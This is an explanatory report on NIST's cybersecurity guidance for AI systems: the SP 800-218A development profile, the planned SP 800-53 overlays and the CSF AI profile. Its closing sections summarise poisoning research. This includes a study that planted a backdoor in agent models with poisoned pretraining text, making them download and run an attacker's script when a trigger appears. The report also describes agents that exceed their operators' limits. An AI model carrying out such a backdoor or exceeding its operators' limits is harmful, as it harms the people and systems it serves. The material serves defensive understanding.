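# NIST cybersecurity guidance for AI systems: the secure development profile, the SP 800-53 overlays and the Cybersecurity Framework profile

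## What NIST's security publications are and why AI systems strain them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes measurement standards and technical guidance. Its computer security publications cover how to write software with fewer exploitable flaws, which safeguards to use to protect a system, and how to check that the safeguards work. Federal agencies must follow some of these publications, while other organizations mostly adopt them voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

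NIST wrote nearly all of this material with ordinary software in mind. The agency is now adapting three parts of it to artificial intelligence (AI): the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), the catalogue of security controls in Special Publication 800-53, and the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). It finished the SSDF adaptation in July 2024. The other two were unfinished in early December 2026, so organizations that already run AI systems have a preliminary draft, an outline and the original texts to work from.

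### How to read the numbers

NIST numbers its publications by series, and its *Reports by Series* lists Special Publications (SP) in the 800s under "Computer Security Series". A letter at the end of a number marks a companion volume. SP 800-53 contains the controls, SP 800-53A explains how to assess them, and SP 800-53B sets out the baselines, which are starting sets of controls. SP 800-218A is likewise a companion to SP 800-218, which contains the SSDF.

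The Interagency or Internal Reports (IR) series is more mixed and includes workshop summaries and research results as well as guidance. Both unfinished AI adaptations belong to this series, even though they extend SP 800-53 and the CSF. The adaptation of SP 800-53 comes from a project that NIST began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In an annotated outline for reviewers, NIST (2026) reserved IR 8605 for the project's overview and method, and IR 8605A to 8605D for the overlays, which are not included in SP 800-53 itself. The CSF adaptation is IR 8596.

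Publications whose numbers begin with "AI" belong to a separate series, so AI 800-1 is not an SP 800 document. It is a draft on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful general-purpose models, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* credits it to CAISI, the agency's AI centre. The same series includes AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning whose codes the overlays cite. NIST may be phasing out the "AI" prefix, since the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) numbers the next edition of the taxonomy SP 2400-102 and calls the AI 100-2 series "historical".

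### From impact level to authorization

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an organization is not supposed to implement all of them. It chooses among them using the Risk Management Framework, described in SP 800-37. NIST designed the framework to fit any type of information system without modification, and AI systems test whether it does.

After some preparation, the organization rates its system under FIPS 199, one of the Federal Information Processing Standards. It separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Limited harm means low impact, serious harm means moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm means high. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system as a whole takes the highest of the three ratings. For example, an outage in a system that screens job applications might do limited harm, but a leak of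 applicants' records or an undetected change to the rankings could do serious harm, in which case the system would rate as moderate.

The rating determines the baseline. NIST keeps three security baselines, one for each impact level, and a privacy baseline in SP 800-53B. They are separate from the catalogue so that different communities can use the same controls in their own way. The organization then tailors its baseline by dropping controls that do not apply, filling in blanks, substituting one safeguard for another or adding guidance. When many organizations face the same problem, someone can do the tailoring once and share the result as an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance that come from tailoring a baseline. The 2026 outline also allows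 for overlays that do not start from a baseline.

Once the controls are running, assessors follow the procedures in SP 800-53A to check them by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanisms. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, authorizes the system to operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

For the AI overlays, NIST assumes a moderate-impact system whose owner has already implemented the moderate baseline. The overlays add only what AI needs beyond that baseline. This keeps them short, but an organization that rated its AI system as low impact would lack some of the controls NIST assumes are in place. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption.

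### AC-6, taken apart

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) has 20 families of controls, from Access Control to Supply Chain Risk Management. Each family has a two-letter code, so AC-6 (Least Privilege) is the sixth control in Access Control.

Its *control text*, a single sentence, limits users and processes acting on their behalf to the access they need for the tasks the organization has assigned them.

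*Control enhancements* follow, with their numbers in brackets. Under AC-6(7), Review of User Privileges, the organization must review the privileges it has granted and reassign or remove those that no longer match its needs. The catalogue leaves blanks, called *organization-defined parameters*, for how often it must do this and for which roles. One agency might write in "every 90 days, for all administrators" and another "once a year, for everyone". An assessor would hold each agency to its own entry, so both could satisfy AC-6(7) while doing quite different amounts of work.

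The *discussion* explains the control but adds no requirements. For AC-6, it states that least privilege applies to system processes as well as people.

AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. For predictive AI, NIST's outline tailors only the discussion of AC-6, which changes NIST's advice but not the formal requirement in the control text and parameters. In the tailored discussion, the organization works out the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines," so the model itself is now among the things that hold access rights. A pipeline is the automated sequence that prepares data and trains or releases a model.

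### Release 5.2.0

The overlay outline links its controls to release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, which NIST (2025) issued on 27 August 2025 in response to Executive Order 14306, on national cybersecurity. The release is about software updates and patches. In its announcement, NIST described the trade-off vendors face between shipping a patch quickly, which gives attackers less time, and testing it thoroughly, which reduces the risk of breaking customers' systems.

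NIST made three additions:

- SA-15(13), Logging Syntax: an electronic format for recording security events, so that teams can reconstruct an incident faster.
- SI-2(7), Root Cause Analysis: a review to find out why an update failed, with a plan of action that the organization then carries out.
- SA-24, Design for Cyber Resiliency: designing systems to withstand an attack and recover from it while their critical functions keep running.

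The announcement lists all three as new controls, though the first two are numbered as enhancements. NIST also revised SI-7(12), on verifying software integrity, and updated the discussion of six other controls and enhancements, including SA-8, on security engineering principles, and SI-2, on fixing flaws. It did not change the baselines, so an organization that implements only its baseline gets none of the three additions.

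### How to build, what to run, what to aim at

The SSDF is a core set of high-level practices for organizations that produce software. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025), NIST explains that few models of the software development life cycle deal with security in detail, so developers usually have to add it themselves. They can add the SSDF's practices to whichever life cycle they use, and each practice breaks down into tasks with examples. NIST finalized version 1.1 in February 2022. It released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, in response to the same executive order that prompted release 5.2.0. The draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on reliable updates, and NIST planned to finalize it by 31 March 2026. SP 800-218A is a community profile of the SSDF, meaning a version with priorities and guidance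 for one sector or technology. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, it adds practices, tasks and recommendations specific to AI model development.

The CSF is broader and is meant as much for managers as for engineers. Version 2.0 has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) relates them to how a whole enterprise manages risk. The functions divide into categories and the categories into subcategories, each of which is an outcome that the organization should achieve by whatever means suit it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows the same structure. Its scope is wider than that of the overlays because it covers both the security of AI systems and the use of AI to improve an organization's defences.

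The SSDF, SP 800-53 and the CSF each treat least privilege differently. The SSDF gives advice on building software, and its task PS.1.1 has a producer store code so that only authorized people, tools and services can access it. In SP 800-53, AC-6 and its enhancements are safeguards that an organization runs on a live system and an assessor can test. The CSF describes outcomes, and under subcategory PR.AA-05 access permissions follow a policy, are enforced and reviewed, and reflect least privilege. A company could use the CSF to decide that it has an access problem, SP 800-53 to choose the remedy, and the SSDF to avoid building the same problem into its next product.

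### What ordinary software security does not expect

NIST is adapting its existing guidance on the grounds that AI systems run on ordinary infrastructure and that the SP 800-53 controls can manage their risks by methods similar to those used for other software. This is clearly right for much of the system. A server that hosts a model needs passwords, patches and logs like any other server, and an attacker can get in through an unpatched one without special knowledge of machine learning. The existing guidance is harder to apply to the model itself and to what people now let models do.

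A reviewer can read the rules that programmers write into ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from training on data and can't be found in any line of code. In an attack called data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, which can change how the model behaves without any change to the code. A later integrity check on the model file will pass, because the file is exactly what the training run produced. Root cause analysis under SI-2(7) also becomes harder, because there may be no faulty line to find. The repair may be another round of training, which can change other behaviour unintentionally.

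Testing a model once, before release, therefore gives less assurance than it would for a conventional program. In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and offered it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The Risk Management Framework already ends in monitoring, but AI shifts the emphasis from the authorization decision to the work that follows it.

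A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They can fit in a single file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's filters and usage limits. Companies have always had files worth stealing, and the catalogue has a safeguard against such theft in SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration. Weights are unusual in that so much of the value sits in one file, which the organization can't simply lock away because the machines that answer users' requests need it loaded.

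Input validation is another weak point. SI-10, Information Input Validation, relies on checks such as rejecting anything but a date in a date field. A language model accepts free text, and it processes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved document as one stream, so a sentence in the document can act as a command. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. A format check does little to stop them because the malicious sentence may be ordinary English.

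AI agents strain a different assumption, that software does what someone told it to do. NIST's use cases describe agents as systems that plan, make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. AC-6 ties access to assigned tasks, but an agent with a broad goal picks its own steps, and its owner can't list in advance every permission those steps will need. An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to. Security teams usually look for an intruder or an employee's mistake, but a control incident may involve neither.

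### Where the three documents stand

SP 800-218A has been final since 26 July 2024, but the overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the date for the first two volumes to the third quarter, which ended in June. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST's project page, still listed no public draft at the start of December. The January outline, with a handful of worked examples for predictive AI, remains the most detailed text. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

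The CSF profile is further along. NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop the following month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants raised the profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy. Three online working sessions followed in April and May 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still had the status "Reviewing Comments". NIST has to release an initial public draft before any final version.

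| Adaptation | What it extends | Latest text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, profile for AI model development | SSDF (SP 800-218) | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| IR 8605 series, control overlays for AI | SP 800-53 | Annotated outline, January 2026 | No public draft; completion planned for 2027 |
| IR 8596, profile for AI | CSF 2.0 | Preliminary draft, 16 December 2025 | Comments under review |

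The names in this table are older than the ones on NIST's website. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers the same things as the old one. The National Institutes of Health interprets it as keeping the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes a model that sorts job applications (*USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

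On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS. The CSF profile became the Cyber SI Profile, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so SP 800-218A and both unfinished texts still use the word AI. SI was already the SP 800-53 code for the System and Information Integrity family. One control in that family, SI-4 (System Monitoring), applies to payroll databases as well as language models.

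## The secure development profile for AI models (SP 800-218A)

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the adaptations that is already final. It goes through version 1.1 of the SSDF task by task and adds advice wherever building an AI model differs from building other software. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed NIST to write the profile, and NIST kept it after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

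The profile reprints the practices and tasks of version 1.1 but leaves out the examples of how to carry them out, so developers also need SP 800-218.

### Forty-eight tasks in four groups

The SSDF divides its practices into four groups, and the code of each group begins the numbers of its tasks:

- Prepare the Organization (PO): policies, roles, tools and secure environments to work in.
- Protect the Software (PS): keeping code safe from theft and tampering. The profile extends this to data and model weights.
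- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): design, coding, review, testing and default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): finding flaws after release, fixing them and working out what caused them.

PW.8, for example, is the practice of testing executable code, and PW.8.2 is the task of designing and running the tests and recording the results.

| Group | Practices | Tasks | New tasks | High priority | Medium | Low |
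|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO | 5 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| PS | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PW | 9 | 19 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| RV | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 48 | 6 | 21 | 22 | 5 |

The six new tasks are tagged "Not part of SSDF 1.1". PO.5.3 covers monitoring how software behaves in development environments. PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 cover protecting training data and model weights, and PW.3.1 to PW.3.3 cover checking data before it is used to train a model. NIST reworded three existing tasks (PO.1.3, PS.3.2 and PW.2.1). It kept the wording of another 30 but added at least one comment about AI to each, and the other nine are unchanged.

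PW.3.1 now covers training data, but it used to be the task of telling suppliers what security they must provide, which is now PO.1.3. A reference to PW.3.1 in an old supplier contract therefore means the supplier task.

The profile rates each task's priority relative to the other tasks. A high-priority task is critically important to the security of model development, and a medium-priority task directly supports that security. A low-priority task is good practice but generally no more important than most others. Booth and colleagues offer these ratings as a starting point for organizations to set their own.

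Each comment on a task is a recommendation (R), which the organization should follow, a consideration (C), which it should think about following, or a note (N), which only gives information. For example, task PW.1.1, on risk modelling, has a recommendation to include threats specific to AI models (PW.1.1.R1) and a consideration to check that no model makes significant security decisions without a human involved (PW.1.1.C2). Even recommendations are optional, because organizations may adapt or omit any item that doesn't suit their risks.

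### Who does what, and where the profile stops

The profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and integrating the model into other software. It does not cover deployment or operation, and the only part of data governance it covers is the security of data used in development. For risks other than cybersecurity, such as privacy and bias, it refers readers to other NIST publications. Some of its recommendations go beyond this scope. PW.3.1 includes checking data for bias as well as poisoning, and RV.1.1 recommends logging all of a model's inputs and outputs, most of which arise after deployment.

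The title limits the profile to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well, perhaps after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A small model that only scores loan applications fits neither description, though its developers could safely follow most of the advice.

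Booth and colleagues write for three audiences:

- *AI model producers* develop their own models.
- *AI system producers* build software that uses a model.
- *AI system acquirers* buy products or services that contain AI.

SP 800-218A does not specify which audience should carry out which task. NIST expects the parties to share responsibility and suggests that an acquirer sign an agreement stating who does each task and how each party will attest that it has done so.

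A hospital might buy a note-taking assistant from a start-up that rents its model from a large AI lab. Only the lab can protect the weights under PS.1.3. The start-up writes the code that passes patients' words to the model, so it is responsible for secure coding under PW.5.1. Responsibility for retesting is less clear. PW.8.2 recommends testing the model again after the lab retrains it, but the lab doesn't know how the hospital uses the assistant, and the start-up may not know that the model has changed. Unless the contract requires the lab to tell the start-up about the change, each can assume that the other has done the test.

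### From policies to default settings

The additions to organizational tasks mostly extend existing policies to people, such as data scientists, whom software security programmes may have overlooked. Under PO.1.2, security requirements should cover model development, model operations and data science, and PO.2.1 calls for defined roles in the same areas. PO.2.2 adds training on threats to AI models. One recommendation under PO.1.1 is that developers select model architectures and training techniques with cybersecurity, privacy and reproducibility in mind.

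In PO.3.1, Booth and colleagues say automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the security work because AI development happens at such a large scale. PO.4.1 adds guardrails throughout development and suggests human approval for security checks that exceed a risk threshold.

Task PO.5.1, on separating and protecting development environments, has six recommendations, more than any other task. Developers should keep sensitive data in approved environments and apply least privilege to training pipelines and model registries, which store and track model versions. They should also limit the computing resources that model users consume during development, configure each environment securely, and monitor continuously for changes to models and for passwords or keys left in plain text. The new task PO.5.3 adds alerts for model activity that looks risky enough to investigate.

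Extensive monitoring of the training run partly makes up for being unable to inspect the resulting model. Developers can version the source code that defines a model and rebuild software from it, but the final weights exist only after training, and nobody can fully track everything that went into them. Where secure practices can't cover part of a model, Booth and colleagues want developers to write down which part.

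For the design stage, PW.1.1 lists AI threats to include in risk modelling, among them data poisoning, theft of weights, supply chain attacks and prompts that make a service unavailable. PW.2.1, on design review, contains no AI-specific comments, but the profile changes its wording to call for review by both a qualified person who had not worked on the design and an automated process, where the earlier text allowed either.

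PW.5.1 covers the code around the model. Developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, clean up or drop any with problems, and encode them so that they can't run as unauthorized code. Encoding works well against malicious web scripts in a model's replies, but much less well against prompt injection.

The SSDF fits AI models worst in code review. PW.7 is about human-readable code, yet its task PW.7.2 now includes scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. A scanner can find malicious code packed into a model file, but a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the weights is harder to detect because it consists of numbers that look like the rest. SP 800-218A acknowledges in its introduction that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, but PW.7.2 sets no standard for how good a scan has to be.

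Developers therefore have to rely more on testing. PW.8.1 lists methods from unit tests to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. PW.8.2 adds that developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new data sources. This is probably the most useful sentence in the testing tasks, because it makes clear when to retest.

The profile adds almost nothing on secure default settings, which PW.9 covers. It makes no additions to PW.9.1, and its only addition to PW.9.2 is a note that developers can document settings earlier in the process. AI products have many defaults that affect security, including which tools the model can use, how long the system keeps conversations and whether content filters are on. Developers have to work out for themselves how PW.9 applies to these settings.

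### A furniture shop fine-tunes a model

Suppose a furniture retailer downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tunes it on old support chats to answer customers' questions about their orders. Fine-tuning makes the retailer a model producer, and building the chat service also makes it a system producer. The retailer has no negotiated agreement with the lab that released the weights, so it has to do most of the checking itself.

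Under PO.3.3, developers configure their tools to produce "artifacts", or evidence of what the developers did. The profile gives attestations about training data as an example but doesn't list evidence for every task, so the records below are ones a sensible company might keep.

The retailer starts with *PO.1.2* and writes down its security requirements, for instance that the assistant must never reveal one customer's order to another and must not issue refunds. Testers can later refer to this dated, approved document. NIST also mentions model cards, short descriptions of a model and its limits, as a possible form of documentation.

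For *PW.1.1*, the team works out what could go wrong. A customer might try to persuade the assistant to reveal someone else's address, or the model might repeat personal details from the old chats. The team also finds that its first design lets the model decide whether a customer has proved their identity, which is the sort of unsupervised security decision that C2 warns about, so the team moves that check into ordinary code. The evidence is a threat model with a decision and a responsible person for each threat, and the record of the design change.

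Next, under *PW.4.4*, the retailer should verify the downloaded model before using it. It compares the file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, with the one the lab published, then scans the file and tests the model. It keeps the hash comparison, the scan report, the test results and the exact version number. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the lab released, but not that the lab trained the model on clean data.

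A related task, PW.6.1, is to consider a safer file format for models, since some formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. NIST gives this task low priority, but a company that loads model files from strangers has good reason to rank it higher.

For *PO.5.1*, the retailer sets up a separate environment for fine-tuning and stores the old chats there after checking them for tampering under PW.3.1. Access lists, configuration records and monitoring logs show who could access the data and who changed the model.

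The developers then write the chat service. Under *PW.5.1* they log and validate the model's inputs and outputs, and they encode its replies so that any script in them can't run in a customer's browser. An auditor could look at the code, the review comments and a sample of the logs.

Under *PW.7.2*, the retailer scans the code and the fine-tuned model, keeps the reports, and opens a ticket for each problem found. Under *PW.8.2*, testers try to make the model violate the requirements that the retailer wrote at the start. They pose as customers, ask for other people's orders in many different ways, and record the results with the version of the model they tested. If the retailer fine-tunes again in March and its last test report is from January, the dates show that it has not tested the new version.

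Finally, *PS.3.2* calls for a record of where every component came from: the base model, the training libraries, the pipeline and the fine-tuned version. It also recommends that a company training a model on sensitive data determine whether to restrict the model to people who could already see that data. A public chat assistant can't work under that restriction, so the retailer would do better to remove personal details from the chats before training and keep a record of that too. It would want to know this before fine-tuning, even though people naturally associate PS.3.2 with release.

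### What commenters wanted

NIST published the draft profile on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and released the final text less than eight weeks later. Two of the responses describe what outsiders thought was missing from the draft.

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, wanted much more automation. It argued that listing controls is not enough without a way to ensure and measure their adoption at scale, and asked for continuous monitoring, real-time alerts and red teaming. It also suggested rewording dozens of items, often to mention tools. OpenPolicy works with AI security companies such as HiddenLayer and Cranium, which stand to gain from such requests.

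OpenPolicy's comments quote much of the draft, so readers can compare it with the final version. NIST added continuous monitoring of training pipelines and model registries to PO.5.1, and PW.8.2 gained a recommendation to retest after retraining. Both changes fit what OpenPolicy wanted, though NIST did not say whose comments led to which changes. RV.1.2 still recommends "periodic" audits, although OpenPolicy proposed continuous ones. OpenPolicy also wanted "automated agents" on the list of threats in PW.1.1, but NIST left them out. That omission looks like a mistake now that AI agents are in wide use.

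M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, had broader requests:

- It suggested building the document around an AI development life cycle. The final text keeps the general software life cycle, for consistency with SSDF 1.1, and encourages organizations to adapt it to whichever machine learning life cycle they use.
- It recommended further guidance on the risks of using AI to write software. The final text makes no distinction between code written by people and code generated by AI, on the assumption that developers should check all of it before use.
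- It asked for a note on the effects of AI on people and society. The final profile remains about cybersecurity.
- It called more detail on AI supply chains "essential", since most organizations will use models that someone else built. The final PW.4.4 adds a check for malicious content in acquired models, but its main advice on verifying them was already in the draft.

Some changes matched neither response. The draft recommended verifying the provenance of all training data, which is impossible for much of what developers collect from the web. The final recommendation is less demanding but feasible. It limits verification to data whose provenance is known, and PW.3.2 adds a record of data whose origin is unknown.

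### Are the tasks too vague to check?

One recommendation under PW.5.1 is to expand secure coding practices "to include AI technology-specific considerations". Almost any company could claim to have done this. PW.8.2 has developers test their models in accordance with their own testing policies, so a company with a weak policy can comply fully and learn very little about its models. SP 800-53 also lets organizations define some parameters in its controls, but an assessor can hold them to what they wrote. The profile has no such parameters, and an organization can drop an item altogether.

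Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* that the SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the methods open so that it can serve organizations of any size, in any sector, with any technology. Producers face different risks and have different budgets, and a practice about compilers is useless to a team that doesn't use one. A detailed checklist would also go out of date quickly, which matters more for AI than for most software. NIST intends the SSDF as a starting point for planning, in which each organization weighs risk, cost and feasibility before deciding how much effort to put into each practice.

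That justifies flexibility about methods, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because outcomes can be specific and some of these aren't. The same draft leaves each organization to define "qualified person", "sensitive data" and "well-secured". A buyer who is told that a qualified person reviewed a model's design learns little until the seller explains what the term means.

The items also differ in how easy they are to check. A buyer can verify retesting under PW.8.2 by comparing two dates, and a digital signature under PS.2.1 in seconds. Leadership's commitment to secure development, under PO.2.3, is harder to check because it could be anything from a large budget to an email. So the objection is right about part of the profile, but a buyer can address much of it by specifying in the contract, for example, which tests the seller must run and which reports it must hand over. A large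 agency can insist on such terms, though a small company buying a standard product usually can't.

Booth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that NIST was considering adding a column of implementation examples to a future version of the profile. NIST has since started a demonstration project, which it describes in *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices*, to show how organizations can carry out SSDF tasks with commercially available technology. The project covers the SSDF in general, so a company fine-tuning a model will still need to do some work to apply it to AI development.

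### Version 1.2 and a profile tied to 1.1

NIST missed its 31 March 2026 target for finalizing version 1.2 of the SSDF. Its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as the final one when NIST updated it on 13 April, and NIST does not appear to have released a final version 1.2 by early December. The profile therefore still matches the current SSDF.

The draft would affect the profile only slightly. It adds two practices, PO.6 with three tasks and PS.4 with four, and NIST lists new or reworded examples for eleven existing tasks. The profile relies on SP 800-218 for these examples, so the changes matter to AI developers. The affected tasks include PO.1.2, PW.1.1, PW.4.4, PW.5.1 and PW.8.2, all of which the furniture retailer used.

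The two new practices would have no AI advice attached until NIST revises the profile. This matters little for PO.6, on improving security processes over time, but more for PS.4, which calls for tested, reliable updates, preferably with customers controlling when they happen. A company that rents a model over the internet often has no such control, and an update can change the model's answers without causing a failure that ordinary software tests would detect. Advice on how much notice to give, or how long to keep the old version running, would be useful.

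The draft also doesn't add the profile's data practice, PW.3, to the SSDF. A software company that adopts version 1.2 without reading SP 800-218A would find no practice devoted to checking training data.

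## Protecting training data and model weights

An attacker who tampers with training data can influence how a model behaves, and one who copies the weights has the finished model. SP 800-218A has separate tasks for protecting training data and weights, and SP 800-53 has controls that apply to each. These tasks and controls work best against someone who breaks in to alter or take a file, and are weaker against poisoned text that developers collect from the web or customers who copy a model by asking it questions.

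### Guarding the data and checking its contents

Task PS.1.2 is to protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and modification. Aligning data teaches a model which answers its developer prefers, for instance through pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of all this data, and the confidentiality of any that isn't public. They also suggest storing the data securely for later reference, though only as a consideration. Keeping a huge dataset is expensive, but it lets the developer go back to the data when the model misbehaves.

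PS.1.2 protects bad data as carefully as good data. Telling them apart is the job of practice PW.3, which has three tasks:

- PW.3.1 (high priority): analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. Suggested methods include filtering, anomaly detection and fact-checking, and developers should consider having a person examine the data.
- PW.3.2 (medium priority): track the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, and note which data has no known origin.
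- PW.3.3 (medium priority): add adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, to the training and testing data so that the model gets better at resisting attacks.

Under PW.3.3, developers deliberately add hostile samples to data they have just cleaned. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend testing the samples and putting guardrails on their use.

Two SP 800-53 controls can apply to training data. Under SR-4, Provenance, an organization documents and maintains the provenance of its systems, components and associated data. Under SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity, it uses tools that detect unauthorized changes and decides in advance how to respond to them. The organization specifies what each control covers, so it could include its training data or leave it out. SI-7 is in the moderate baseline, but SR-4 is in none of the three security baselines, so an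 organization has to choose to add it.

SR-4 also suits purchased equipment better than scraped text, because a company can trace a server to a handful of suppliers, while a web dataset may have millions of authors, most of them anonymous.

### What a matching hash proves

Integrity tools usually compare cryptographic hashes, the digital fingerprints that the furniture retailer used to check its downloaded model. If a file's hash matches last month's, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

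Suppose a developer downloads ten million web pages in March, hashes them, and starts training in May. If the hashes still match in May, nobody has altered the pages on the developer's servers. But if an attacker posted poisoned pages in February, the developer hashed those too, and they will pass every later check. PS.1.2 and SI-7 protect the data only from March onwards, so the developer has to rely on PW.3 for anything that happened earlier.

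A supplier may have hashed a dataset after it was poisoned, so a matching hash doesn't show that the data is safe. Under PW.4.4, developers therefore verify the provenance and security of acquired datasets as well as their integrity.

### How little poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. If that percentage is 0.1%, large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most people could plant.

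Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). They trained the others, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

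The poisoned documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each one started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled output.

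They also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This makes larger datasets easier to attack, because they offer more places to plant a document while the number of planted documents needed stays about the same. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. So knowing that a page came from Wikipedia, as PW.3.2 requires, isn't enough to trust it. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with fine-tuning data.

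But gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the study didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one side experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

### A backdoor that survives clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went on to test a more harmful backdoor through the whole training process. They trained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands, using only clean data for training on example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the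 attacker's server, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without touching the model again.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a targeted company's machines without the attacker planting it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

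| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests. A developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the imitation conversations and 92.7% with the prose. This is a problem for PW.3.1, because the more effective form is also harder to filter out.

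These results are less alarming given how many poisoned documents the main experiment used. The number must have been about 500,000, because Hu and colleagues used 2,500 at their lowest poisoning rate, which was 200 times lower than the main experiment's 0.1%. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the command still appeared on 1.4% of prompts, and an attacker may need only one success, but that figure comes from a single training run. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, though the attack became more effective as the tested models grew.

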